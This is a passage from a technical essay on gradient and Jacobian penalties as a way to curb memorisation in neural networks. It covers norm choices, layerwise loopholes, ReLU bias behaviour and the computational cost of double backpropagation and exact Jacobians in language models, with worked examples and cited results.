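| 2 | 0.881 | 0.238 | 0.210 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 10 |

From the top row to the bottom, the logit becomes ten times steeper but the loss gradient falls by a factor of about 600. The loss gradient, $(p-y)w$, does not depend on how the model came to fit the label. If a correctly labelled robin and a mislabelled cat both reach a probability of 0.993 in the same model, they have the same loss gradient, even if the model has memorised only the cat.

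Fitting a wrong label can lower the penalty. Suppose $w$ has length 5 and the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.007. The loss gradient then has length 4.97. Flattening the model would reduce this length, but so would raising the wrong label's probability to 0.993.

The same thing happens in deep networks. For any classifier with a softmax and cross-entropy loss, Varga and colleagues prove that $\nabla_x\ell = J_z^\top(p-y)$, where $y$ is now a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Once the network fits the example, $p-y$ is close to zero, so the gradient is too unless the logit Jacobian $J_z$ is very large. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study penalties that stop a model relying on a chosen concept, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. For a linear model with squared loss,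 they show that the loss-gradient penalty vanishes at every exact fit, including one that relies only on the unwanted concept.

Varga and colleagues had to tune λ more carefully for the loss-gradient penalty than for the others, probably because the loss gradient vanishes during training. With 2,000 MNIST training images, the penalty still raised test accuracy from 97.39% to 97.89%, slightly more than a penalty on the logits did (97.79%). With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the logit penalty did better, raising accuracy from 55.63% to 59.24%, compared with 57.45% for the loss-gradient penalty. A penalty that acts mainly before the network fits its examples can evidently help generalisation, but adding it to a network that has already memorised its training set would do very little.

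Penalising the probability gradient has a similar weakness, and it also barely penalises confident mistakes. When the given label has a probability of 0.007, the probability gradient in the example is 0.033, whereas the loss gradient is 4.97. Varga and colleagues recommend penalising the logits instead, but their evidence is weak. The exact penalty reached 97.76% on the logits and 97.63% on the probabilities, a difference that was not statistically significant.

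A penalty on the logit Jacobian counts any change shared by all the logits as sensitivity, even though adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The penalty can also be too strong, because a useful classifier needs its logits to change with the input. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, write the logits near an input as $J x + c$, where $c$ is a local offset that weight decay keeps small. Suppose the correct class has to lead another by 5, the offsets contribute at most 1 of that, and the input has length 10. The two classes' rows of the Jacobian must then differ by at least 0.4. When Walker and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images, only large values of λ drove the Jacobians to zero, and performance then degraded severely.

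### Frobenius, spectral or nuclear norm

A matrix's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how much it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The usual norms combine them differently:

$$\lVert J\rVert_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\sigma_i^2},\qquad \lVert J\rVert_2=\sigma_1,\qquad \lVert J\rVert_*=\textstyle\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

The last of these is the nuclear norm. Two Jacobians with the same Frobenius norm can differ on the other two:

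| Singular values | Frobenius | Spectral | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.73, 1.73, 1.73 | 3 | 1.73 | 5.20 |

If two Jacobians have the same Frobenius norm, a spectral penalty is lower for the one that spreads its sensitivity evenly across directions, while a nuclear penalty is lower for the one that is sensitive in only one direction. Penalising the squared Frobenius norm shrinks each singular value in proportion to its size, whereas penalising the nuclear norm reduces them all at the same rate, so the small ones reach zero first. A spectral penalty acts only on the largest singular value, as *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) points out for weight matrices.

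The argument that limiting a network's slope reduces memorisation concerns the spectral norm of the Jacobian, which measures the steepest slope in any input direction. A nuclear-norm penalty could leave the network steep in a few directions, and a mislabelled example may differ from its neighbours along one of them.

Researchers have often preferred the spectral norm but used the Frobenius norm instead. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) derives a spectral penalty but replaces it because computing it requires a singular value decomposition. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) penalises the Jacobian's spectral norm itself rather than a looser bound obtained from the weights. In *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) use the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the most sensitive direction from repeated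 vector-Jacobian and Jacobian-vector products. They prefer the spectral norm because Frobenius norm estimates that need little computation are noisy, and because driving the spectral norm to zero drives the Frobenius norm to zero too. Their method gave better adversarial robustness than earlier penalties on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Varga and colleagues' "spectral regularisation" is, despite its name, a Frobenius penalty. It multiplies the logits by random weights, adds them up and penalises the squared norm of the sum's gradient, which on average is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm. If the random weights form a vector of length 1, the gradient's norm is at most the spectral norm, which explains the name. But the squared gradient norm averages 3 for both matrices in the table, so they receive the same average penalty although their spectral norms differ by a factor of 1.7.

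*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) penalises the length of the Jacobian's longest row, $\max_i\lVert J_i\rVert$, which is the sensitivity of the most sensitive logit. Unlike the Frobenius norm, this length does not grow with the number of outputs. If 1,000 logits each have a gradient of length 1, the Frobenius norm is 31.6 but the longest row still has length 1. The paper reports better generalisation on image classification than with earlier Jacobian penalties.

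Walker and colleagues compared Frobenius and nuclear penalties on MNIST with one that directly pushes each row of the Jacobian to align with the input. A Frobenius penalty estimated from one random direction gave the best robustness and the closest alignment. This is partly because, in a network without bias terms, the logits at $x$ equal $J x$. Any part of the Jacobian perpendicular to $x$ has no effect on the logits, so the task loss does not remove it, and the penalty can do so without making the fit worse.

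They also prove that if training can change the loss on each example independently, with a fixed limit on $\lVert J\rVert_F^2+\lVert c\rVert^2$ at each example, then the lowest loss requires every row of the Jacobian to be a multiple of the training example, so the network compares its input with a stored template.

This is a problem if the penalty is meant to reduce memorisation. Walker and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per training image, where each unit responds to its own image and no other in the training set, much like the lookup table in the previous section. But such template units need not prevent generalisation. Walker and colleagues' Frobenius penalty shortened the delay between fitting the training set and doing well on new data, known as grokking. On MNIST, networks trained with the penalty reached good test accuracy after 329 epochs instead of 2,070.

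### The nuclear norm of a composed function

Computing the nuclear norm directly means building the whole Jacobian and decomposing it. For a network that maps one 1,024 × 1,024 colour image to another, the Jacobian alone would take nearly 40 terabytes. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, avoid this by splitting the network into two parts, $f(x)=g(h(x))$, and penalising the Frobenius norm of each. They start from a known fact about matrices:

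$$\lVert A\rVert_*=\min_{UV^\top=A}\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert U\rVert_F^2+\lVert V\rVert_F^2\bigr).$$

When $A$ is the single number 4, splitting it as 1 × 4 gives ½(1 + 16) = 8.5, while the balanced split 2 × 2 gives ½(4 + 4) = 4, the nuclear norm. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of $f$ is the product of the Jacobians of $g$ and $h$, so half the sum of their squared Frobenius norms is never less than its nuclear norm. Scarvelis and Solomon's theorem says that the best achievable totals are equal:

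$$\inf_f \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell+\eta\lVert J_f\rVert_*\bigr]=\inf_{g,h}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\bigl(\lVert J_g\rVert_F^2+\lVert J_h\rVert_F^2\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where η is the penalty strength.

The theorem covers all smooth functions, with any number of features between $h$ and $g$, and averages over a continuous distribution of inputs. A real network has a fixed architecture and a finite training set, so for any particular network the two-part penalty is only an upper bound on the nuclear norm. In tests with two and five inputs, where the exact solution is known, the two versions reached nearly the same value. (Scarvelis and Solomon also replace the Jacobians with small random perturbations, which a later section explains.)

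Splitting a network in two and penalising the Frobenius norm of each half's Jacobian approximates a nuclear norm penalty on the Jacobian of the whole network. The nuclear norm penalty favours a few steep directions over many gentle ones.

### The output alone or every layer

A penalty on the output uses the Jacobian of the whole network, which is the product of the layers' Jacobians. A layerwise penalty adds up the layers' own norms, with $h_0=x$ and $h_L$ the output:

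$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0}\right\rVert_F^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right\rVert_F^2 .$$

The two can differ enormously, because large sensitivities inside the network may cancel before they reach the output. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

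$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(100x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(99x-9.9).$$

Suppose the training examples are at −1 and 1. At −1 both units are off and the slope is 0. At 1 the units have slopes of 100 and 99, but the output's slope is only 1. An output penalty therefore stays small, even though the output climbs by 10 between 0 and 0.1, where only one unit is on. The layerwise penalty at $x=1$ includes 100² + 99² = 19,801 for the hidden layer, so it reflects steepness that the output penalty does not.

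A penalty on hidden layers has its own loophole. Dividing the weights and biases going into the two units by 100 and multiplying the weights coming out by 100 leaves the function unchanged, but lowers the hidden layer's penalty from 19,801 to about 2. Penalising the output layer as well largely closes the loophole, because the same rescaling raises that layer's penalty from 2 to 20,000. The total is lowest, at about 398, when the scaling factor is about 10. The two penalties balance as in the split of 4 into 2 × 2, which stops the total from falling to zero.

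Normalisation layers make the loophole easier to exploit. A typical one subtracts the mean of a representation and divides by its standard deviation, so (3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01) both become (1, −1). A layer just before the normalisation could shrink its representation a hundredfold, cutting that representation's squared Jacobian norm by a factor of 10,000, without affecting anything later in the network. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, apply normalisation throughout. Measuring the Jacobian after the normalisation avoids the problem. The logits are also safer to use because they normally go straight into the softmax, so shrinking them changes the probabilities.

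Jukić and Šnajder penalise all the layers when they fine-tune language models. A later section reports the gains. Varga and colleagues suggest differentiating with respect to hidden features instead of the input. Distances between hidden features may reflect similarity better than distances between pixels.

### Training examples, unlabelled examples or points in between

The usual penalty averages over the training examples, but it can average over any set of inputs $U$:

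$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\lVert J(u)\rVert_F^2 .$$

Penalising the loss gradient requires labelled examples, but penalising the other Jacobians does not. Scarvelis and Solomon, for example, trained a network to remove noise from photographs using 288,000 corrupted ImageNet images and no clean copies. It scored 23.10 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, close to the 23.37 of a network trained on pairs of clean and noisy images.

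Varga and colleagues tested whether a penalty at the training points also smooths the function between them. They trained a network on 100 noisy samples of a sine curve. The penalty made the whole learned curve smoother, and the best λ cut its mean squared error tenfold. The network could have represented a curve that was flat at every sample and steep elsewhere, since it learned one when they added a second copy of each sample 0.001 away with the same value. The result may not carry over to images, because the samples covered an interval of length 2 and were about 0.02 apart on average, while the gaps in thousands of dimensions are far larger.

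Measuring at points in between closes those gaps directly. Let $x_t$ be a random point on the line between two examples. By the slope argument, the average slope along that line is at least $\Delta/r$, the difference in outputs divided by the distance. The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so

$$\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\lVert J(x_t)\rVert_F^2\bigr]\ge\left(\frac{\Delta}{r}\right)^2 .$$

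For the two cat photographs in the previous section, where that slope is 3.2, the average penalty is at least 10.2 whatever the shape of the curve. For a cat and a correctly labelled dog that have the same two outputs as that pair but are a distance of 2 apart, the minimum is only 0.16. Such a penalty is therefore largest for output differences between close neighbours, as the slope argument requires. But 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs, so random pairing would rarely select a mislabelled image and its nearest neighbour.

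### Why ReLU biases receive no signal

Fel and colleagues also derive how a gradient penalty updates each part of a ReLU network. For a single output, the rate of change in an input direction $v$ is

$$w^\top D_L W_L\cdots D_1 W_1\,v ,$$

where $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$, $w$ holds the output weights, and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The biases do not appear in the product. They can affect it only by switching a unit on or off, and a small enough change in a bias almost never does that. The penalty's derivative with respect to every bias is therefore zero almost everywhere.

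Suppose we penalise the slope of a single unit, $f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+b)$, at $x=1$. The slope is 6 for any bias above −2 and 0 for any bias below it. Lowering the bias from −1.9 to −2.1 would remove the penalty, but at −1.9 the penalty is locally constant in $b$, so its gradient does not change the bias. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the weights 3 and 2.

Varga and colleagues observed in 2017 that the penalty doesn't update the biases. They also noted that the penalty jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, though they saw no resulting training problems. Fel and colleagues add that if the derivative is taken with respect to a hidden layer, the penalty doesn't update the layers below it either, because those layers affect that derivative only by switching units on or off.

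The result holds for penalties on the logits. Penalties on the loss or the probabilities update the biases, because $p$ depends on them. When the loss gradient is penalised in logistic regression, the bias update pushes $p$ towards the label, even if the label is wrong. With smooth alternatives to ReLU, penalties on the logits also update the biases, because the slopes of these activations change gradually.

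Biases matter for memorisation because they set how narrowly a unit responds. In Walker and colleagues' template network, every training image has length 1, and each unit computes the dot product of its input with its own image, then subtracts a threshold (the bias). If the most similar other image has a dot product of 0.9 with the unit's image, the threshold is 0.95, and the unit's value on its own image is 0.05. Raising a logit by 5 then takes an output weight of 100, which gives a slope of 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would double the unit's value and so halve the weight and slope needed, and the unit would still be off for every other training image. The penalty shrinks the output weight but does not move the threshold, which only the task loss can change.

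## What the exact penalty costs in a language model

Penalising the input gradient roughly doubles the arithmetic in a training step, while penalising the exact Jacobian of a language model's hidden layers multiplies it by millions. Both penalties require double backpropagation, but the exact Jacobian requires it for far more derivatives.

### Double backpropagation step by step

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ from an input $x$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. Let $w=2$, $x=1$ and $y=1$. A training step that penalises the squared input gradient goes as follows:

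1. A forward pass computes the prediction, 2, and the loss, 0.5. It keeps intermediate values such as the error, $wx-y=1$.
2. A backward pass to the input computes the input gradient, $g=(wx-y)\,w=2$. The software records each operation in this pass, just as it did in the forward pass, so that it can differentiate the result.
3. Squaring the gradient gives the penalty, $g^2=4$. In a real model $g$ is a vector, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries.
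4. Another backward pass, this time to the weights, differentiates the task loss plus λ times the penalty.

The penalty's derivative with respect to the weight is

$$\frac{d(g^2)}{dw}=2g\,\bigl[(wx-y)+wx\bigr]=4\times(1+2)=12 .$$

The bracket has two terms because the weight affects the input gradient in two ways. The weight multiplies the error in the backward pass, which contributes 1, and helps determine the error in the forward pass, which contributes 2. The final backward pass must therefore run through both earlier passes. With λ = 0.1, the derivative of the total loss with respect to the weight is 2.2, of which 1 comes from the task loss and 1.2 from the penalty.

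Software normally discards its record of the backward pass. In PyTorch, a common library for training networks, the option `create_graph=True` keeps it. If a program keeps the value of $g$ but not the record, it treats the penalty as a constant. The reported loss still includes the penalty, but the weight's derivative is 1, as in ordinary training. Huan and Yuan (2026) warn about this mistake in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They study why language models respond less to the middle of a long text, and one of their remedies is a penalty on input gradients.

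There is also a way to do without the record. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) relies on the fact that a backward pass is itself an ordinary calculation, only a constant factor longer than the forward pass, so forward-mode differentiation works on it too. For the input-gradient penalty,

$$\nabla_w\lVert g\rVert^2 = 2\,\frac{d}{dt}\,\nabla_w\,\ell(x+t\,g)\Big|_{t=0},$$

where $g$ stays fixed on the right-hand side. The program computes the usual weight gradient and, alongside it, how fast that gradient changes as the input moves in the direction $g$. In the example, the weight gradient is $(wx-y)x$, which changes at a rate of 3 as $x$ changes. Multiplying by $g=2$ and by the 2 in front gives 12 again.

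### One pass gives every example's loss gradient

A backward pass from a single number takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Differentiating every output separately multiplies that computation by the number of outputs, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows by counting the multiplications in each layer.

A single backward pass from the sum of a batch's losses gives the input gradient for every example. Each example's embedded input affects only its own loss, so the derivative of the sum with respect to that input is the gradient of that example's loss. Batch normalisation would break this because it mixes examples, but transformers normalise each token separately. The examples share the same weights, so the pass gives only the sum of their weight gradients. A per-sample penalty is therefore much easier to compute for input gradients than for weight gradients.

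Training code usually averages the losses over a batch, which divides every input gradient by the batch size. With 32 examples, each squared norm is then 1,024 times too small unless the code first multiplies the gradients by 32.

Huan and Yuan point out that a single backward pass gives the input gradient at every position, so a long text does not need one pass per token either. Training on a penalty built from these gradients takes longer than ordinary training by a constant factor and needs more memory for the record of the backward pass. Checkpointing saves some of that memory by storing only some of the intermediate values and recomputing the rest.

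The loss gradient misses some sensitivity, however. A language model predicts the next token at every position, and each embedding affects the predictions at its own position and all later ones. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $i$ of a text with $L$ positions, the gradient at position $j$ is

$$g_j=\frac1L\sum_{i\ge j}\nabla_{x_j}\ell_i .$$

The terms in this sum can cancel. Suppose moving the embedding of "doctor" in some direction raises the loss on the later word "hospital" at a rate of 3 and lowers the loss on "university" at the same rate. Both predictions are sensitive to "doctor", but together they add nothing to the gradient in that direction. Separating the terms takes one backward pass per prediction, or 2,048 for a text of 2,048 tokens.

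Huan and Yuan construct a similar case in which two routes through the network contribute to the gradient. At the beginning, middle and end of a text, the route that skips the layers contributes 1, ½ and 1, and the route through attention contributes −1, ½ and −1. Either route alone would make the beginning and end four times as influential as the middle, measured by the squared gradient, but the total gradient is 0, 1 and 0.

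### Counting passes for the full Jacobian

A language model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 represents each token by 4,096 numbers at every layer. For a 2,048-token input, the embedded input and each layer's output each contain 4,096 × 2,048 numbers, or about 8.4 million. The Jacobian of one layer's output with respect to the embedded input therefore has about 8.4 million rows and 8.4 million columns, or 7 × 10¹³ entries.

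About half of the matrix's entries are zero because, under causal attention, changing an embedding cannot affect earlier positions. For a single text, storing the full matrix at 16 bits per entry would take 141 terabytes, and storing the matrices for all 32 layers would take about 4,500 terabytes.

The number of passes depends on the direction of the calculation. In reverse mode, each backward pass gives one row of one layer's Jacobian, so each layer needs 8.4 million passes. A pass that starts at layer k crosses k layers, which averages 16.5 of the 32, so the total is equivalent to 8.4 million × 16.5, or roughly 138 million, full backward passes. In forward mode, each pass gives one column of every layer's Jacobian, so 8.4 million passes are enough for all 32 layers.

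| Penalty on | Full passes, reverse mode | Full passes, forward mode |
|---|---|---|
| The loss gradient | 1 | 8.4 million |
| The last layer's response to the embedded input | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Every layer's response to the embedded input | 138 million | 8.4 million |
| Every layer's response to the layer just below | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Every layer's response to one token's embedding | up to 138 million | 4,096 |

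If a pass took a tenth of a second, 8.4 million passes would take nearly ten days, and 138 million would take more than five months. Either computation would give the penalty for only one text at one point in training. Running 8.4 million passes over 2,048 tokens would also process 17 billion tokens, enough for a sizeable training run.

Huan and Yuan's rule is to use forward mode when there are fewer input directions than output directions, and reverse mode when there are fewer output directions. An image classifier has few outputs, so reverse mode can compute its exact Jacobian in few passes. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) replaces $d+1$ forward passes, for an input of $d$ numbers, with one backward pass per class. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph and ten classes, that is 10 backward passes instead of about 150,000 forward passes. A transformer layer has as many outputs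 as inputs, so neither mode offers a comparable saving.

Skipping the calculations that the zeros make unnecessary saves only about half the work in the linear layers. The feed-forward part of a layer allows a bigger saving because it treats each token separately. A program can change the same coordinate of every token at once and still separate the effects, so 4,096 passes give that part's exact Jacobian. This doesn't work for a whole layer, because attention mixes the tokens.

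### Memory is avoidable but time is not

No program has to store the 141 terabytes. The squared Frobenius norm is a sum over the Jacobian's columns, and so is its derivative with respect to the weights:

$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2=\sum_{j}\lVert Je_j\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla_w\lVert J\rVert_F^2=\sum_{j}\nabla_w\lVert Je_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $e_j$ is the direction that changes only input number $j$. The program can compute one column, square and add its entries, find the effect on the weights, and then overwrite the column with the next one. A column takes up 17 megabytes per layer, or about 540 megabytes for all 32 layers. A modern graphics processor (GPU) has room for that, along with the record of a single pass.

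Time is different, because the missing columns can't generally be worked out from the ones already computed. Suppose we have measured the response to every input number but one. The network's output might not depend on the last number at all, or it might change sharply with it, and the measurements so far would be consistent with both. Combining several input numbers in each pass doesn't help, because with fewer passes than input numbers, some direction remains untested and the norm depends on it. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The next section describes a method that estimates the norm from a few random directions instead of computing it exactly.

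### Constant factors

The loss gradient needs only one extra pass, so what matters there is how expensive that pass and its derivative are. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, count the multiplications for a linear layer $Y=XW$, where $X$ holds the layer's inputs and $W$ its weights. The forward pass takes one. If $G$ is the gradient that arrives from the layer above, the backward pass takes two:

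$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial X}=G\,W^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W}=X^\top G .$$

An ordinary training step therefore takes three multiplications per linear layer. Cai and colleagues needed Hessian-vector products, which measure how the weight gradient changes as the weights move in a chosen direction. Computing one by differentiating through the backward pass takes about nine multiplications per layer.

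An input-gradient penalty takes fewer, because the pass to the input can skip the weight gradient. *The importance of tensor handling and implementation of physics-informed DeepONets* (2026) notes the same saving in networks that solve physical equations. Counting by Cai and colleagues' method gives six multiplications:

| Calculation for one linear layer | Ordinary training | Input-gradient penalty | Hessian-vector product |
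|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for the layer's inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for the weights | 1 | – | 1 |
| Differentiating the input-gradient formula | – | 2 | 2 |
| Differentiating the weight-gradient formula | – | – | 2 |
| Going back through the forward pass | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The six multiplications include the weight gradient of the task loss, because the final backward pass handles the loss and the penalty together. The penalty therefore doubles the matrix multiplications in the linear layers. The running time may not double, because it also depends on attention, memory traffic and how well the hardware is used. A later section gives results on language models, including measured slowdowns.

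The same method shows how much computation training on the exact Jacobian would take. Each column requires one matrix multiplication per linear layer in the forward pass and two more when backpropagating to the weights, as many as an ordinary training step. With 8.4 million columns, a single step on one text would take at least as much computation as 8.4 million ordinary steps on it.

### Fast attention code without a second derivative

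Attention compares every token with every earlier one, and the simplest code stores the results in a table with one row and one column per token. At 8,192 tokens, the tables for 12 attention heads and 4 texts take up 6.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry, and differentiating twice requires several such sets of tables. FlashAttention, a widely used method, avoids storing full tables by computing them in small tiles that fit in the processor's fast on-chip memory, and recomputing the tiles during the backward pass.

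This speed comes from hand-written code for the forward and backward passes. Software can differentiate through the backward pass only if someone has also written its derivative. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that none of PyTorch's fast attention options supports this second differentiation, so exact double backpropagation has to use the slow version, which stores the tables.

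*GradMem* (2026) had the same problem. It trains a model to store a text in memory by taking gradient steps as it reads, so training has to differentiate through those steps. Double backpropagation through attention took more computation than any other part of training. A custom implementation cut the backward pass from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds at 1,024 tokens, and peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes.

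Givans and colleagues extended FlashAttention's tiling to the second derivative. The difficulty lies in the softmax, where each token's derivatives depend on sums over its whole row of the table. An ordinary backward pass needs one such sum per token, $D_i$. Differentiating again needs two more, $\alpha_i$ and $E_i$. Since $E_i$ depends on $\alpha_i$, and the final results depend on both, a straightforward program would sweep through the table four times. FlashBoB needs only two sweeps, because it can add up everything that doesn't involve $\alpha_i$ and apply a correction at the end of the row:

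$$E_i=E_i^{\circ}-\alpha_iD_i ,$$

where $E_i^{\circ}$ is the part that does not depend on $\alpha_i$. The result is exact. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, but the extra memory grows only in proportion to it.

Givans and colleagues timed a single attention layer with 12 heads and 4 texts on an A100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The middle column gives the faster of two kernels adapted from GradMem:

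| Tokens | Slow PyTorch version | GradMem kernel | FlashBoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.8 ms | 1.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 2,048 | 69 ms | 23 ms | 7.5 ms |
| 4,096 | 266 ms | 89 ms | 26 ms |
| 8,192 | out of memory | 357 ms | 95 ms |
| 16,384 | out of memory | out of memory | 366 ms |

At 256 tokens, the slow version added less than a millisecond, so someone fine-tuning a model on short texts may not need special code. At 2,048 tokens, it was nine times slower than FlashBoB.

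The gains were smaller in complete models, where attention is only part of the computation. Across the ten language models tested, FlashBoB made a second-order step 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory. For Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, the time for a step on 4,096 tokens fell from 653 to 247 milliseconds, and memory use fell from 153 to 40 gigabytes.

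Givans and colleagues ran only one full training test, which used a second-order optimiser, Sophia-H, and no input penalty. Sophia-H uses Hessian-vector products to estimate how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes, and adjusts its steps accordingly. They trained GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens and updated the estimate every ten steps. Training took 3.30 hours with the slow attention and 1.52 hours with FlashBoB, and the final losses were almost identical (3.667 and 3.666).

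Much of that saving came from steps that needed no second derivative, because the standard setup used slow attention for those too. Givans and colleagues also compared FlashBoB with a hybrid that used slow attention only for the curvature estimates. FlashBoB was 1.22 times faster than the hybrid with an estimate every ten steps and 1.70 times faster with one every two steps. An input-gradient penalty usually needs a second derivative at every step, so it might gain at least as much. Its double backward pass through attention is the same mathematical operation as the one in the curvature estimates, but the optimiser's timings do not measure training with the penalty.

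Forward-mode differentiation doesn't avoid the problem, because the fast attention code needs a forward derivative as well. For *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) had to write their own code to compute Jacobian-vector products through FlashAttention. They used these products to estimate which parts of a teacher model's output would help a student model learn.

### Carrying the Jacobian forward with ChainzRule

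One proposal promises the exact layer Jacobians for about the price of a forward pass. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, introduce ChainzRule, a network that computes its own Jacobians as it runs. Each unit applies a learned polynomial φ to a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs. Along with the output of layer $l$, the network computes that layer's Jacobian with respect to the original input:

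$$S^{(l)}=\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\phi'(z^{(l)})\bigr)\,W^{(l)}\,S^{(l-1)} .$$

Training adds λ times the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of all the $S^{(l)}$ to the loss. Martnishn and Anderson say this penalty has the same asymptotic complexity as a forward pass, $O(L\cdot H^2)$ for $L$ layers of $H$ units, and avoids a second-order graph.

The claim about computation is wrong. In a forward pass, each layer multiplies its weights by a vector of $H$ numbers, which takes $H^2$ multiplications. To update the Jacobian, it multiplies the same weights by an $H \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the number of inputs, which takes $H^2d$. Martnishn and Anderson give the correct figure elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that carrying the Jacobian takes $O(d\cdot C_f)$ operations, with $C_f$ the number of operations in a forward pass. They put the alternative, double backpropagation, at about $3C_f$.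 By their own figures, ChainzRule's method takes more computation whenever the input has more than a few numbers.

Their largest MNIST network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and ten outputs, so a forward pass takes about 535,000 multiplications. Carrying the Jacobian takes about 105 million, nearly 200 times as many. The factor is less than 784 because the first layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix with rescaled rows. A GPU can do 105 million multiplications in a tiny fraction of a second, so the extra computation is easy to overlook in a network this small. In the 32-layer language model, each $S^{(l)}$ would be the 141-terabyte matrix.

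ChainzRule avoids a backward pass through a backward pass, but training still has to compute how the weights affect each $S^{(l)}$, which involves the second derivative of φ. It also has to store the matrices or recompute them.

The penalty reduced sensitivity in the largest MNIST network with ordinary ReLU units, cutting the 99th percentile of the input gradient's norm from 3.63 to 1.68, while test accuracy fell from 97.97% to 97.24%. Martnishn and Anderson also report that it controls extreme gradients better than a standard input-gradient penalty, but that comparison is hard to interpret. In their smallest polynomial network, the input-gradient penalty changed neither the mean gradient (0.224) nor the accuracy (95.94%), so it was probably too weak or not working. Their other tests used reviews, each summarised as 300 numbers, and the final layers of a small image network. They leave open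 whether the method scales to large transformers.

### An exact formula for the output head

One part of a language model has a Jacobian norm that is easy to compute exactly. The output head turns the last hidden state $h$ into logits $Wh$ and then, through the softmax, into a probability $o_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. Row $i$ of $W$ is token $i$'s output embedding, $w_i$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, start from the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to $h$, whose row $i$ works out as $o_i(w_i-\mu)$. Here $\mu=\sum_j o_jw_j$ is the average output embedding, weighted by probability. Squaring and adding up the rows gives

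$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2=\sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

Without the formula, a program needs 4,096 Jacobian-vector products through the head, one for each number in the hidden state. With it, the program needs only two more products with $W$, one to find $\mu$ and one to find every $w_i\cdot\mu$. Each takes about as much computation as computing the logits. The formula contains no derivatives, so the program can differentiate it during training with a single ordinary backward pass.

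For two tokens with output embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the squared norm is 0.5 when both are equally likely, 0.065 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.0008 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The norm is also small when the probability is spread over many tokens. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely and each embedding is at a distance of 1 from the average, the squared norm is 0.001. A network could therefore lower a penalty on this norm by making its predictions more confident or by spreading its probability over many tokens.

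Liu and colleagues use the formula to measure stability and do not train on it. They divide a chosen tolerance by the norm to estimate how much the hidden state can change while the probabilities stay within that tolerance. Across 309 varied prompts, this margin had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens. Across 360 confident predictions, that correlation was only 0.08, and the margin correlated more strongly with the gap between the top two logits (0.62).

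The head's share would be even simpler if the penalty used the logits' Jacobian instead. That Jacobian with respect to $h$ is $W$, so the head's share would be ordinary weight decay on the output embeddings.

Both versions leave out how strongly the hidden state responds to the embedded input, which depends on all 32 layers below the head. The formula for the probabilities is also a poor indicator of verbatim memorisation, because the norm is close to zero for any confident prediction, whether the model is completing a memorised phone number or a common phrase.

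## Estimating the penalty with random directions and small perturbations

Computing a language model's exact Jacobian takes millions of passes, but one pass in a random direction gives an estimate of its squared Frobenius norm that is correct on average. Comparing the outputs for two slightly different inputs also avoids the need to differentiate twice during training. Both shortcuts introduce errors, some of which affect whether the penalty can act on a memorised example.

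### The random-projection estimate

Draw a vector $v$ with one random number per output. The numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A backward pass from the weighted sum $v\cdot f(x)$ gives the vector-Jacobian product $v^\top J$. If $J_i$ is row $i$ of the Jacobian, the squared length of this product is

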